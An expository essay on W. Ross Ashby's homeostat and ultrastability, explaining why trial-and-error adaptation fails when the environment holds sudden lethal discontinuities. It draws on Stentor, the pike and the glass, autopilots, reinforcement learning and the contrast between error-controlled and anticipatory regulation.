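# Why trial-and-error adaptive systems fail when the environment contains sudden lethal discontinuities

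## Adaptation by trial and error, and the machine built to show it

Trial and error is the simplest way for an animal or a machine to come to behave well in surroundings nobody prepared it for. The learner tries an action, switches to another if that goes badly, and keeps the first one that stops the trouble. It doesn't need to understand its surroundings, but it does need to survive its mistakes, and in some surroundings a mistake can kill at once and without warning.

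W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), a British psychiatrist, was an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. He wanted to know how a brain that works like a machine can still produce behaviour that suits the animal's needs. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) argued that blind trial and error could account for a surprising amount of this behaviour, and described the homeostat, a device he had built in 1948 to demonstrate the idea. In a chapter on criticisms, he admitted that the method is nearly useless where a small step can take the system from safety to death without warning, and he thought that animals have the same weakness.

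The online notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* lists Norbert Wiener and Herbert Simon among the people he influenced, and calls the book clear and persuasive but wrong in places. One error is the second edition's claim that all isolated systems of the relevant kind go to an equilibrium, since some chaotic systems never settle. This error doesn't affect the book's account of trial and error, which requires only a system that keeps some ways of behaving and drops others.

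### What Ashby meant by trial and error

Ashby tied the phrase down with five conditions.

1. The organism makes trials only when something irritates or dissatisfies it.
2. Each trial lasts for a finite time.
3. Trials go on following one another while the irritation lasts.
4. The next trial is different from the last one, but has no special relation to it and is no better.
5. The process stops at the first trial that brings relief.

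A trial is one way of behaving, kept up long enough for its result to show and then retained or dropped. This is stricter than everyday usage. Someone looking for a lost key rules out the rooms already searched, so each new guess is a little better than the last. Under the fourth condition, the system can't rule out what it has already tried. Under the fifth, it stops at the first behavior that works, even if untried ones would work much better. And because of the first condition, it changes nothing until something is already wrong.

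### The kitten and the fire

Ashby's recurring example was a kitten that meets an open fire for the first time. It may paw at the fire as if it were a mouse, stalk it, sniff at it, or walk almost into it. If the kitten is cold, it may also sit too far away to get warm. An experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold, moving back when the fire burns more strongly and closer when it burns low. The behaviour has changed for the better, and Ashby needed to define "better" without appealing to purposes.

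Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps an animal's essential variables within the limits needed for survival. Body temperature is one such variable. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has little effect, but he will soon die if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. Essential variables are also linked, so when a rat's pulse drops to zero, its breathing soon stops and its body cools to room temperature.

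Much of the body does this without learning. When blood glucose falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose; when it rises above 0.18 per cent, the kidneys pass the excess into the urine. The cat regulates its skin temperature in a similar way by changing its distance from the fire, but it had to learn to do so.

Ashby's explanation of how a mechanism could adapt relies on quantities that stay constant for a while and then jump, as the resistance of an electric fuse jumps when the fuse blows. He called such a quantity a step-function, and the states that set off the jump its critical states. Suppose the connections that govern a kitten's movements near a fire are step-functions that hold steady while its skin is comfortable and change, in no particular direction, when its skin gets hot enough to hurt. The kitten's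 way of behaving will then keep changing until the kitten stops getting hurt, even if it doesn't know what a fire is.

A critical state is thus a value at which the system drops its present way of behaving and tries another. Ashby put these values between the normal range of the essential variables and the limits compatible with life, so that the system meets them before it dies. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, asked how an essential variable can go out of bounds without causing death, and in what sense it is essential if it can. The 1952 book has a reply, which is that there are two boundaries, an inner one that prompts a change and an outer one that kills. The reply works, but it depends on the world being such that a variable spends some time between the two boundaries before it reaches the outer one.

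Ashby called a system "ultrastable" if it changes its own settings whenever it reaches a critical state, and keeps doing so until it no longer reaches one. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) describes ultrastability as a second-order feedback loop, meaning one that acts on the system's own regulating machinery. For a cat near a fire, the first loop runs between the cat and the fire, and the cat moves back when it feels heat. In the second loop, the cat's skin temperature can change the connections that determine how it responds to heat.

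An automatic pilot shows the difference. Connect it properly to the ailerons, the hinged flaps that roll an aeroplane, and the plane comes level after every gust. Connect it in reverse and it adds to every roll, and goes on adding to the very end. An ultrastable pilot connected in reverse would also make the roll worse at first. But once the roll reached a critical state the settings would begin to change, and the first suitable one would bring the plane level again. (The plane needs enough height to last until then.)

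The selection is rough and can reject a workable setting. In a worked example with two variables, Ashby took a system through four settings. The third had a stable resting point, but by then the system's state had drifted so far that its path led outwards, and it dropped the setting along with the bad ones. A way of behaving that would work from a calm start can fail when the system tries it during an emergency.

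### The homeostat

Ashby built the homeostat as an independent test of this reasoning. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The machine has to keep the swing of all four magnets from their central positions within bounds.

Each magnet carries a wire that dips into a small trough of water with an electrode at either end, so the wire picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's position. That voltage controls a vacuum tube, and the unit puts out a current roughly proportional to the magnet's swing. The current goes to the other three units, where it runs through coils that push their magnets. Two controls on the way into each coil set the direction of the push and how much of the current gets through.

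So every magnet disturbs every other, and the result depends on the control settings. At some settings, the four magnets move to the centre and actively resist being pushed away from it. At others, each swing causes a larger one, and the magnets move away from the centre with increasing speed.

Up to this point the machine is ordinary, because somebody has to set its controls by hand. To make it ultrastable, Ashby gave each unit a stepping switch with 25 positions, each of which put a different component into the circuit. He took the component values from a published table of random numbers so that they would not reflect any design. The four switches together give 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 combinations.

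A switch moves only when its own magnet has swung to about 45 degrees, the machine's critical state, where the current becomes strong enough to close the relay that drives the switch. Another device interrupts the circuit at regular intervals, so a switch can take a step only every two or three seconds. At that rate the machine would need between nine and fourteen days to go through all its combinations. If the switch moved on too quickly, however, it would pass over a good setting before the magnet had time to swing back, and if it waited too long, a bad setting could do serious damage.

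The simplest recorded run used a single unit, whose output fed back to its own magnet through the switch. The magnet is stable when the returning current opposes its swing and unstable when the current adds to it. The run began with a stable setting, so when the operator pushed the magnet aside, it came straight back. Then the operator reversed the connection. The magnet swung further out until it passed the critical angle, and the switch moved one step. The new setting happened to suit the reversed connection, and the magnet returned to the centre.

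The operator now reversed the connection a second time, and the magnet again moved away from the center. This time the switch went through three unstable settings before reaching a stable fourth. The magnet returned, the switch stopped moving, and a last push from the operator confirmed that the magnet was stable.

Other runs tested the machine in more difficult surroundings. With two units joined, the operator reversed the first magnet's effect on the second by hand. The switches then moved to a setting that reversed the second magnet's effect on the first, which cancelled the operator's change. This took one step the first time and three the next. Ashby also tried complications he had not thought of while building the machine. He joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together. The system became unstable, and the switches moved until they reached a combination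 of settings that was stable with the fibre in place. When he gently lifted the fibre away, the machine became unstable again because the new combination depended on it.

In one run Ashby acted as trainer, and he wanted the second of three magnets to move opposite to the first. He pushed the first magnet, and if the second moved the same way, he forced the third to an extreme position. He had to do this twice. On the third push the second magnet moved the opposite way, and it continued to do so. "Punishment" here meant driving a variable past its critical state, and Ashby thought that pain does the same in an animal.

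These runs are good evidence that the principle works, but the conditions were easy. The magnets moved smoothly, and a magnet that swung past 45 degrees did the machine no harm. Battle, a researcher at the University of the West of England, later followed up a suggestion of Ashby's and used the classic homeostat circuit to keep a mobile robot within range of a light, first in simulation and then with a physical robot. As expected, tests showed that an arrangement of connections found in simulation also worked in the physical robot.

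### From magnets to animals

To show that this applies to living things, Ashby began with *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond animal that fixes itself to debris and draws in food with a current of water. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings had described how it responds to a cloud of carmine grains, a red dye, in that current. At first nothing changes. Then the animal bends to one side, more than once if necessary. If the grains keep coming, it briefly reverses the beat of its cilia, the fine hairs that drive the current, to throw the grains off. If that fails, it contracts into its tube, where it is safe but cannot feed. After about half a minute it comes out, and if it meets the grains again, it contracts at once, skipping the earlier responses. Eventually it tears loose and swims away to build another tube elsewhere.

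Ashby matched this to his machine piece by piece. The irritation corresponds to the critical state, each response is a trial, and the trials end when the irritation does. Jennings had already seen that aimless change can lead to adaptation as long as something rejects the bad results and keeps the good. He gave no physical account of how the bad results are rejected, but Ashby believed he had supplied one.

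*Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) describes how a failed replication in 1967 discredited Jennings's observations among specialists. But the experimenters had used a different species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which prefers to swim about and swam away whenever the carmine reached it. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019) returned to Jennings's species, *Stentor roeseli*, in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*. Carmine rarely had any effect in their experiments, so they used plastic beads in a solution of sodium azide and saw every response Jennings had listed.

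Individuals varied a lot, and few went through the whole series, but the order appeared in the statistics. All 44 animals that detached had contracted first. Where an animal showed both contraction and a milder response (bending, or a change in the beat of the cilia), the milder one came first in 40 of 44 cases. The choice between contracting again and detaching looked random. If an animal detaches after any given contraction with probability p, the share still attached after k contractions should be (1 − p)^k, and the measured decline gave p = 1 − e^(−0.689), or 0.50. On average, the animals behaved as if they had an even chance of detaching after each contraction, however many times they had already contracted.

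This supports Jennings more fully than Ashby. A coin toss fits the fourth condition, but a regular order from mild responses to drastic ones is more than "only different". Dexter and colleagues suggest that the order may have spared the animal from moving when it had found a rich feeding place. If so, *Stentor* inherits some information about what to try first, while the homeostat's switches have none. Jennings had also chosen conditions that are harmless if brief, so the animal could work through four or five responses.

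Ashby's second case was a rat in a box with a metal floor that shocked it and a pedal that stopped the shocks. At first the rat jumped, ran, squealed and bit at the floor until it happened to press the pedal. After ten rounds it usually went straight there. He also cited an experimenter named Marina, who had cut two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eyeball and reattached them crosswise, so that the muscle that used to turn the eye outwards now turned it inwards. When the wound healed, the two eyes still moved together. Ashby argued that, to the brain, a crossed muscle is a change in the surroundings like any other, and that an ultrastable brain would compensate for it as the homeostat does for a reversed connection. He acknowledged that he was assuming mismatched eyes disturb the brain strongly enough to set off new trials.

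Ashby wanted to claim more than a resemblance. Suppose a drug slows a frog's heart in every test on one day and speeds it up in every test on the next. Something must have stayed constant through each day and changed overnight, as a step-function does, or the results would not have been so regular. Ashby concluded that any determinate system which switches from one regular way of behaving to another must contain such quantities, and that an animal which adapts by trial and error must have its critical states between comfort and death. The logic is hard to fault, but it leaves open how much of an animal's adaptation is trial and error in his strict sense. By his own account, there was almost no direct evidence for step-functions in living tissue in 1952.

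### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the field of computer science that studies learning by trial and error. At each step, the learner, or agent, observes the state, meaning whatever it has to take into account, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule that gives an action for each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the agent's goal as finding the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards, V(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)], where s stands for states, a for the actions that π chooses and T for the last step. V(s₀) is the value of the starting state under that policy. Because the agent does not know beforehand which actions bring high rewards, it has to explore, taking some actions to find out what they lead to. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning*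 (2024) treats the balance between exploring and using what the agent already knows as one of the field's central problems.

Reinforcement learning resembles the homeostat in that neither is given the correct action, and both change their behavior according to the results of their actions. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the two ideas in a framework where animals learn by reinforcement to keep internal quantities stable. These quantities, such as core temperature and sodium level, are essential variables under another name.

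Reinforcement learning adds memory, among other things. Ashby conceded that a homeostat that adapts to one environment and then to a second has to start again from nothing when it returns to the first, because the second adaptation normally wipes out the first. He partly got round this by repeatedly reversing one connection during a run until the switches came to rest on a setting that was stable both ways. But he thought a system was very unlikely to adapt to many environments by such luck. A reinforcement learner can store its past observations, actions and rewards and go on learning from them. Its policy can also prescribe different actions for different states, so learning about one need not erase what it learned about another.

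The other addition is a graded estimate of value. In the run with three failures, the homeostat had no success until the fourth setting, which succeeded completely, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. Reinforcement learning is closer to the puppy's progress, since its algorithms typically build up information gradually about the best action in each state, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). The agent therefore learns something even from a poor result, and it can go on improving after the first action that does tolerably well. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes reward, which measures performance now, from value, which measures it over the long run. An agent that estimates value may therefore accept a small loss for the sake of later results. The basic learning cycle still follows Ashby's order, in which the agent acts first and learns the result afterwards.

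## Ashby's argument that lethal discontinuities defeat the homeostat

Ashby criticized the homeostat in the eleventh chapter of *Design for a Brain*, where he first explained what would count as a criticism. Unlike the designer of a calculating machine, he wanted to copy the brain rather than outperform it, and a good copy should fail where the original fails. He then listed four ways in which an ultrastable system can fail to adapt, one of which occurs when the environment changes in jumps.

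### The relay and the spring

In all his successful runs, Ashby had arranged for the magnets to act on one another smoothly. He then asked the reader to imagine that the homeostat also controls a relay, an electrically operated switch, which normally does nothing. But if the magnets pass through one particular state, picked arbitrarily, the relay releases a powerful spring that drags them away from their central positions.

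The homeostat would do nothing to avoid the special state. If a swing carried the magnets towards it, they would continue into it and set off the spring. Ashby concluded that the machine's method is "essentially useless" where the environment contains such "lethal" discontinuities. In general, a lethal discontinuity is a point where a small change of state or action takes a system from safety to irreversible failure, with no graded harm in between.

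He gave the argument only a few lines, because earlier chapters had supplied the premises. Put together, it runs like this:

1. An ultrastable system changes its way of behaving only when it reaches a critical state.
2. A change can save the system only if it comes before the essential variables reach their fatal limits, so the critical states must lie between the normal values and the fatal ones.
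3. At a lethal discontinuity, the system passes from normal values to fatal ones with no useful time in between.
4. So no corrective trial begins in time.

Premise 1 is true by definition, but it means that an ultrastable system does not distinguish between a setting that brings the magnets very close to disaster and one that keeps them well clear, provided that neither leads to a critical state.

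Ashby first stated premise 2 when he was matching *Stentor* to his machine, and later derived it from his definition of trial and error. If an organism makes trials only when something irritates it, its critical states must lie outside the comfortable range. They must also lie within the fatal limits, because otherwise the organism would die before it made a trial. Ashby also listed this condition among the six things that an animal's genes would have to specify for it to grow into an ultrastable system. The margin between pain and death is therefore largely inherited, and it suits the dangers that the animal's ancestors met.

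Ashby stated premise 3 too loosely. The spring drags the magnet through the critical angle of 45 degrees, so the critical state still comes before the fatal limit, as premise 2 requires. The machine fails because it has too little time to respond. If T is the time the system takes to get from the critical state to the fatal limit, and D is the time one trial needs to take effect, a trial can save the system only if T is greater than D, and n trials in a row need T to be greater than about nD. The homeostat's switches step every two or three seconds, so there is time for about four trials if the magnet takes twelve seconds to drift out to its limit, and for none if a spring pulls it there in a tenth of a second. T would be zero only if the system really did skip the values in between.

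### A special state at 30 degrees

Suppose a single unit has a stable setting and, as in Ashby's machine, a critical angle of 45 degrees. The special state is at 30 degrees, and the magnet breaks at 90.

The magnet swings back to the centre when released from 20 degrees or from 29 degrees. The returning current is a little stronger from 29 degrees, but the switch doesn't move and no part of the machine is in an unusual condition, so the setting has passed every test the machine can apply. At 30 degrees, the relay releases the spring and the magnet shoots past 45 degrees. The current to the switch then comes on, but the magnet breaks before a new setting can have any effect.

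If the special state were at 60 degrees, the machine might avoid it. The switch would start stepping at 45 degrees, and if the magnet were drifting slowly, a suitable setting might turn it back before it reached 60. The machine would then have avoided the spring without any information about it, because it moves away from everything beyond 45 degrees.

Bringing the critical angle in to 25 degrees would work in this example, as long as the magnet moved slowly enough between 25 and 30 degrees. But the machine would then throw away settings that can cope with swings of 25 to 45 degrees, and somebody would have to know about the special state beforehand. The problem is worse with four magnets because, as Ashby noted, their critical states form a kind of four-dimensional cube around the central position. The special state could be any combination of angles inside it, such as 5 degrees on one magnet,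 12 on another and zero on the other two. A cube small enough to exclude that combination would leave the magnets hardly any room to move. These angles are harmful only because of what somebody has connected to them.

### If the machine survives the spring

Suppose instead that the magnet is strong enough not to break, and that the spring lets go after a few seconds and resets itself. While the spring holds the magnet beyond 45 degrees, the switch steps to new settings. If the setting in force when the spring lets go also carries the magnet through 30 degrees, the spring pulls again and the switch steps again. This continues until the switch reaches a setting, if there is one, that lets the magnet settle without passing through 30 degrees. The machine has then adapted to the spring, although it never had any warning of it.

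Ashby had already done something very close to this. In the run where he acted as trainer, he did the job of the relay and the spring himself, forcing a magnet to an extreme position after each wrong response until the machine gave the right one. He called this punishment in his ninth chapter. It is the same kind of event that makes the method "essentially useless" in his eleventh, except that the punishment did no lasting damage.

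The relay and spring defeat the homeostat because it gets no warning of the first accident and doesn't survive it. These are separate failures, since a warning would let it avoid the first accident, while survival would let it use that accident to avoid the next. A system that survives can do without warnings if it can tolerate some accidents, and a system that always gets a warning and acts on it doesn't need to be able to survive accidents.

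Survival has to include the ability to recover. If the spring never releases the magnet, the magnet may be undamaged, but no setting can bring it back, and the switch will keep stepping for as long as the current lasts. Even when the machine does recover, it gains only a setting that happens to keep the magnet away from 30 degrees. It stores nothing about 30 degrees itself, so if a later disturbance from another source makes it drop that setting, it may run into the spring again.

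### The pike and the glass

Ashby gave the example of a pike in an aquarium that fails in the same way. A sheet of glass separated the pike from some minnows, and it struck the glass every time it dashed at them. He explained that the pike failed at first to avoid the collision because it went so suddenly from not seeing the glass to feeling the blow on its nose. The pike felt no change in the water as it neared the glass, unlike a kitten, which feels more heat as it approaches a fire.

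But Ashby had used the same pike two chapters earlier as an example of training, with the glass as the trainer. The pike's dash causes the blow, the blow is strong enough to change its behaviour, and the blows stop when the pike stops dashing. This makes the pike comparable to the homeostat that survives the spring. The example is good evidence that a sudden change catches an animal unprepared the first time, but it is not evidence about dangers that kill.

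Ashby did not separate lethal discontinuities from sudden ones in general. He introduced the pike as failing with "just the same type of environment" as the machine, and his summary omitted the word "lethal" and referred only to sudden discontinuities. This broader claim is too strong, and his own training run is evidence against it. His other examples, the stalking cat, the trap and the poisoned bait, do end in death and better fit the narrower claim about lethal discontinuities.

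| | Survivable | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual** | A kitten walks towards a fire. Its skin gets hotter as it goes, and a small burn heals. It can turn back in time, and it can also learn from a burn. | An aeroplane at high altitude has an autopilot connected in reverse. The roll builds up over many seconds, so an ultrastable pilot can try several settings before the plane crashes. |
| **Sudden** | A pike hits a sheet of glass. Nothing hurts until the collision, but the pike lives and can change its behaviour afterwards. | The homeostat reaches the special state and the spring breaks it. No trial starts in time, and there are no later ones. |

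Trial and error can work in every case but the last. For the aeroplane, success depends on fitting enough trials into the time available.

### Failures of other kinds

The spring defeats a machine that has no defect. Ashby stated explicitly that this failure occurs even when the critical states are correctly placed relative to the fatal limits. He treated badly placed critical states as a separate weakness, in the animal or machine itself.

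His main example of that weakness was a seven-year-old girl, described by Boyd and Nie, who could not feel pain but seemed otherwise healthy. Before she was a year old, her parents had noticed that she didn't cry when she hurt herself. At one year old she had a crooked arm, and an X-ray showed a recent fracture and dislocation. She showed no sign of pain when doctors set it without an anaesthetic. Three months later she injured her right elbow in the same way. At the seaside she crawled over the rocks until she had torn the skin from her hands and knees. Several times her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against the hot stove.

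Most of these injuries did not involve a lethal discontinuity. Rock scrapes skin away gradually, and other children stop crawling long before the skin is gone. The girl had time to change her behavior but lacked the mechanism that makes a child do so. An ordinary sense of pain would have protected her from the rocks and probably from the stove. More sensitive magnets would not protect the homeostat from the spring, because at 29 degrees there is nothing for them to detect.

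Tasteless poison is harder to classify. Animals spit out strychnine because it is very bitter, but they have no defence against a poison with no taste or smell. Ashby attributed this to badly placed critical states, because the poison doesn't stimulate any nerve strongly enough to interrupt chewing and swallowing. That is reasonable if the animal could have had a taste receptor for the poison. But for an animal without one, a fatal mouthful is very like the relay and spring, since everything is normal until it is too late. Whether the failure is due to the sense organs or the environment depends on whether any sense organ could have detected a warning sign beforehand.

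Another of Ashby's four failures is a badly chosen delay between trials, which the homeostat's interval of two or three seconds was meant to prevent. Ashby admitted that scientists knew little about the best delays for animals, but he had little doubt that animals often give up on a trial too early or persist with a useless one for too long. A better delay can cure this failure but can't help with the spring, which leaves less time than any trial needs.

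The remaining failure occurs in environments where many variables affect one another. The system may never be in danger there, but it takes too long to adapt. Ashby pointed out that intelligence tests also treat problems with a few independent parts as easy and those with many connected parts as hard. Later in the chapter he calculated the time needed for a related task, finding one setting that suits several environments. Suppose that each setting has an independent one in ten chance of being stable in each environment. The chance that it will be stable in all N environments is then 1 in 10^N. If the system needs one second on average to find a setting for one environment, the average time for N environments is t = (1/10) × 10^N seconds, which is 100 seconds for three environments and about 32 years for ten.

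Ashby called the length of the search the most serious of the difficulties, and said that success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure. Several of his later chapters describe systems that shorten the search because their parts can adapt somewhat independently. A shorter search gives the magnets fewer chances to enter a special state, but it doesn't protect the system when they do.

### The autopilot near the ground

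Before making these criticisms, Ashby had written that an ordinary autopilot has to be joined to the ailerons with care, whereas an ultrastable one "could safely be joined to the ailerons at random." That claim now looks too generous. He meant it as a point about how much a designer has to specify. To stabilise a linear system with a thousand variables, the designer has to adjust at least a thousand parameters correctly. For an ultrastable system of the same size, the designer has to specify only about six things, because the system finds the rest by trial and error.

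This is safer when the plane is higher. Suppose the pilot starts changing its settings when the plane has rolled to 45 degrees and tries a new one every three seconds, and the plane falls at 50 metres a second while out of control. From 3,000 metres, the pilot has a minute, enough to try twenty settings. From 100 metres, it has two seconds, so the plane hits the ground before the pilot has finished trying the first new setting.

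At low heights, a wing can strike the ground before the roll reaches the critical angle. If a wing extends 15 metres from the body of the plane, and the body is h metres up, the wing tip touches level ground when the plane has rolled to the angle θ for which 15 × sin θ = h. At a height of 13 metres this angle is about 60 degrees, which is beyond the critical angle of 45 degrees. At 10.6 metres the two angles are equal. At 5 metres the wing strikes the ground at about 19 degrees, well within the range that the autopilot treats as normal. This has the same effect as the special state at 30 degrees, although nobody has altered the autopilot. A critical angle that suits a plane at cruising height is too large for the same plane when it comes in to land.

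The ordering condition on critical states therefore depends on how well a system fits its surroundings, and the system can stop meeting it when only the surroundings change. The condition also limits when Ashby's method is useful. The designer leaves hundreds of connections unspecified and lets the machine find them by trial and error, which saves a lot of work where the plane can survive the errors.

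### What the shared failures prove

Ashby argued that the homeostat's failures "support, rather than discredit" the claim that it resembles the living brain, because animals tend to fail in the same situations. This is a sound reply to the objection that a hidden spring defeats the homeostat. If hidden springs defeat animals too, that failure is no reason to reject the homeostat as a model of the brain.

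The shared failure of animals and the homeostat is much weaker as positive evidence that the brain is ultrastable. It supports that hypothesis only if animals would be more likely to fail with ultrastable brains than with brains that worked on some other principle. When a lethal event gives no sign of itself, failure is almost certain either way. An animal that learned by small improvements would die, and so would one that lived entirely by inborn reflexes, or one that could reason but had no information to reason from.

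The girl who felt no pain is better evidence. If pain is what makes children change their behaviour, an otherwise healthy child who can't feel it should keep injuring herself, and this girl did. Her case would be more surprising if children learned to avoid hot stoves mainly by watching other people. But it fits any theory in which pain drives learning. In reinforcement learning, for example, pain would be a negative reward, and the learner would make graded adjustments, whereas Ashby's machine makes random jumps. We can't tell from her case which of these happens in a child.

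If shared failures count in the homeostat's favour, failures that only the homeostat has should count against it. Ashby listed some immediately afterwards, including its all-or-nothing success and its loss of old adaptations. Even the comparison over sudden dangers is inexact. He wrote that the homeostat would take no step to avoid the special state, but only that living organisms are "apt to fail", which allows for some animals escaping.

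Ashby's stronger claim, that an organism which adapts by trial and error must be ultrastable, depended on a proof that the organism contains step-functions. He may have doubted this proof soon after he published it. In the index to his notebook for that year, *Volume 16 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (Ashby, 1952), he entered a "fault in book, to be corrected" next to an item about faults in the first "proof" concerning step-mechanisms. A flaw in the proof would weaken the extension to animals, but it would not affect the relay and spring, because the homeostat's step-functions are switches that Ashby put in himself.

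### The second edition and later accounts

Ashby rewrote much of the book for the second edition of 1960. He reduced its 24 chapters to 22, gave the homeostat its own chapter, and added one called "The Recurrent Situation." Chapter 11, which in 1952 was called "Fully Connected Systems" and opened with the four failures, became "The Fully-joined System." It is unclear from the titles whether Ashby kept the relay and spring in the revision.

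According to the closing summary of the second edition, as quoted in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, an animal's genes can provide a mechanism that, in any given environment, "will inevitably tend to adapt to that particular environment." The summary makes no exception for environments with lethal discontinuities. By the 1952 argument, the claim is wrong for an environment that contains the relay and spring, unless "tend" allows for animals that die before they adapt.

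Ashby returned to continuity in *Volume 17 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* (1952), in a long review of ways to speed up adaptation. He included it among the constraints that shorten a search, whereas in the discussion of the spring its role had been to keep the machine safe.

Some later definitions of ultrastability leave out the margin between the threshold that triggers reorganisation and the fatal limit, and Ashby's argument depends on that margin. *Information Measures of Complexity, Emergence, Self-organization, Homeostasis, and Autopoiesis* (2013) describes a "viability zone" bounded by the limits of the essential variables. If a variable crosses those limits, the system has a chance of finding new parameters that bring it back. Ashby had two boundaries, but this definition has one, so taken literally it starts the repair when the system stops being viable. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*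 likewise describes a reorganisation that begins when essential variables pass certain thresholds, "regardless of external conditions." That is a fair account of the trigger, but whether the reorganisation helps depends on how far the threshold is from the fatal limit and how fast the environment can carry the system across the gap.

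## Where a warning comes from, and when there is none

The homeostat fails against the relay and the spring because no information about the danger reaches it in time. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) described in general terms where such information can come from. In his scheme, a disturbance D starts outside the animal or machine and acts through the environment T on the essential variables E. A regulator R, such as a brain or a thermostat, can also act on T. Regulation succeeds if R's responses keep E within acceptable limits whatever the disturbance. To do this, R needs information about D, and its success depends heavily on the route that information takes.

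### The mouse and the water bath

When a cat approaches, a mouse may get to its hole before the claws strike. Information has gone straight from the disturbance (D) to the regulator (R), and the essential variables haven't changed, because the mouse is unhurt. Ashby described this as reacting to the threat rather than to the disaster. Correction in response to a sign of the threat, before any harm begins, is called anticipatory regulation.

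His contrasting case was a water bath with a thermostat. A person who saw someone bringing a cold flask to put in the bath could turn up the heat beforehand, but the thermostat gets no information about the flask until the water begins to cool. The same is true of a draught from an open door. This is error-controlled regulation. The correction starts only after the harm has begun, because information from D reaches R only through T and E. Some of the body's own regulation works this way. People who move to high altitude develop more red blood cells only after their tissues have been short of oxygen, not when they decide to move.

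The homeostat is error-controlled too, since its switches move only after a magnet has swung too far.

A longer route takes more time, and Ashby pointed out that many regulating systems have ways to reduce the delay. Nerve fibres develop an insulating sheath that speeds up their signals. A port gets news of a ship with a perishable cargo by cable instead of by messenger. He also included the sense of smell, which helps differently, by giving the animal information from further away.

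An animal can use both kinds of regulation for the same variable. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, gave the example of a cow, whose brain responds to a fall in blood temperature by making the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. The error-controlled reflex is only a reserve. Conant and Ashby called error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior". They were right about the best result each method can achieve, but error control has the advantage of working against causes that nobody foresaw. A thermostat, for example, corrects for a cold flask, a draught and a leak in the same way.

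### Why error control cannot be perfect

Ashby used a table to show the limits of error control. Each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell shows the resulting outcome. He assumed that no column contains the same outcome twice, so different disturbances always produce different outcomes under the same response. A regulator that can detect the disturbance may be able to choose a response in every row that produces the required outcome.

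If the response depends only on the outcome, two disturbances that led to the same outcome would meet the same response. But two disturbances that meet the same response have different outcomes, so no two disturbances can lead to the same outcome. The regulator therefore achieves nothing, however well it is designed.

Thermostats do achieve some control because they can respond to one moment's temperature and so affect the next, whereas the table allows only one round of play. Ashby also gave a simpler, informal argument for the same conclusion, and this one applies to real machines. The regulator gets information about the disturbance only through changes in the essential variable. The steadier it keeps that variable, the less information it gets, and if it kept the variable perfectly constant, it would get none.

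Suppose a bath would settle 10 degrees too cold without a heater, and the heater adds K degrees for every degree of shortfall. The remaining shortfall e is then 10 − Ke, so e = 10/(1 + K). With K = 9, the bath stays 1 degree too cold, and with K = 99, it stays 0.1 degrees too cold. No value of K brings the shortfall to zero, because at zero the heater would be off.

Engineers can remove even this last tenth of a degree by making the heater respond to the running total of past shortfalls, so that it stays on after the shortfall has gone. But the total builds up only once the water has cooled, so the heater still responds only after a first error. Improving this kind of controller therefore doesn't help when the first error is fatal.

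### Small errors as warnings

Error control works in practice because most harm increases gradually. Ashby gave the example of a land animal that runs short of water. It passes through many stages of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and if it turns back halfway and finds a pool, the regulation has worked, although the animal has suffered. When an essential variable changes continuously like this, a small error serves as a warning, giving the regulator the information it needs to prevent a large one.

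Ashby noted that his argument up to then had divided the states of the essential variables sharply into "normal" and "lethal". Under that division, small errors don't exist. While the animal lives, its essential variables have the single value "normal". Because this signal doesn't change until the animal dies, it carries no information before then. This is the same difficulty as in his 1952 argument, but he now explained it in terms of information, in a way that covers any error-controlled regulator, whether or not it makes random changes.

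Besides changing continuously, the variable has to change slowly enough for the regulator to respond, and the animal has to register the small errors, which the girl who felt no pain could not do.

A cat's bite is close to all or nothing, so a mouse's essential variables give it very little warning. But anticipatory regulation can use the cat's distance, which changes gradually and does the mouse no harm at any value above zero. It can also use a sign that is either present or absent, such as another animal's alarm call.

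### What a sign is good for

A sign is useful only to a regulator that can respond to it suitably. Ashby described a railway signalman in fog who knows about the disturbance, but lacks information about the system he controls because he has trouble finding out where the trains are.

The regulator also needs enough different responses. Ashby proved what he called the law of requisite variety, which in its simplest form applies to the table described above. If the table has nine disturbances and three responses, even the best regulator leaves at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes. An animal that can only freeze will do badly if some of its enemies hunt by smell, however early it notices them.

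The system also has to connect the sign with the harm. A mouse may see a cat clearly and still walk up to it. This problem is smaller in error control, because the signal is the harm itself or the start of it. The sight of a cat is harmless in itself, so for anticipatory regulation the mouse needs some model of what tends to follow.

Conant and Ashby tried to prove that every good regulator must contain a model. They defined a regulator as optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose that in the same state of the system, a regulator's responses sometimes lead to outcome A and sometimes to outcome B. Shifting some of the probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. If several responses lead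 to that outcome, the simplest optimal regulator always uses the same one. Its response is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

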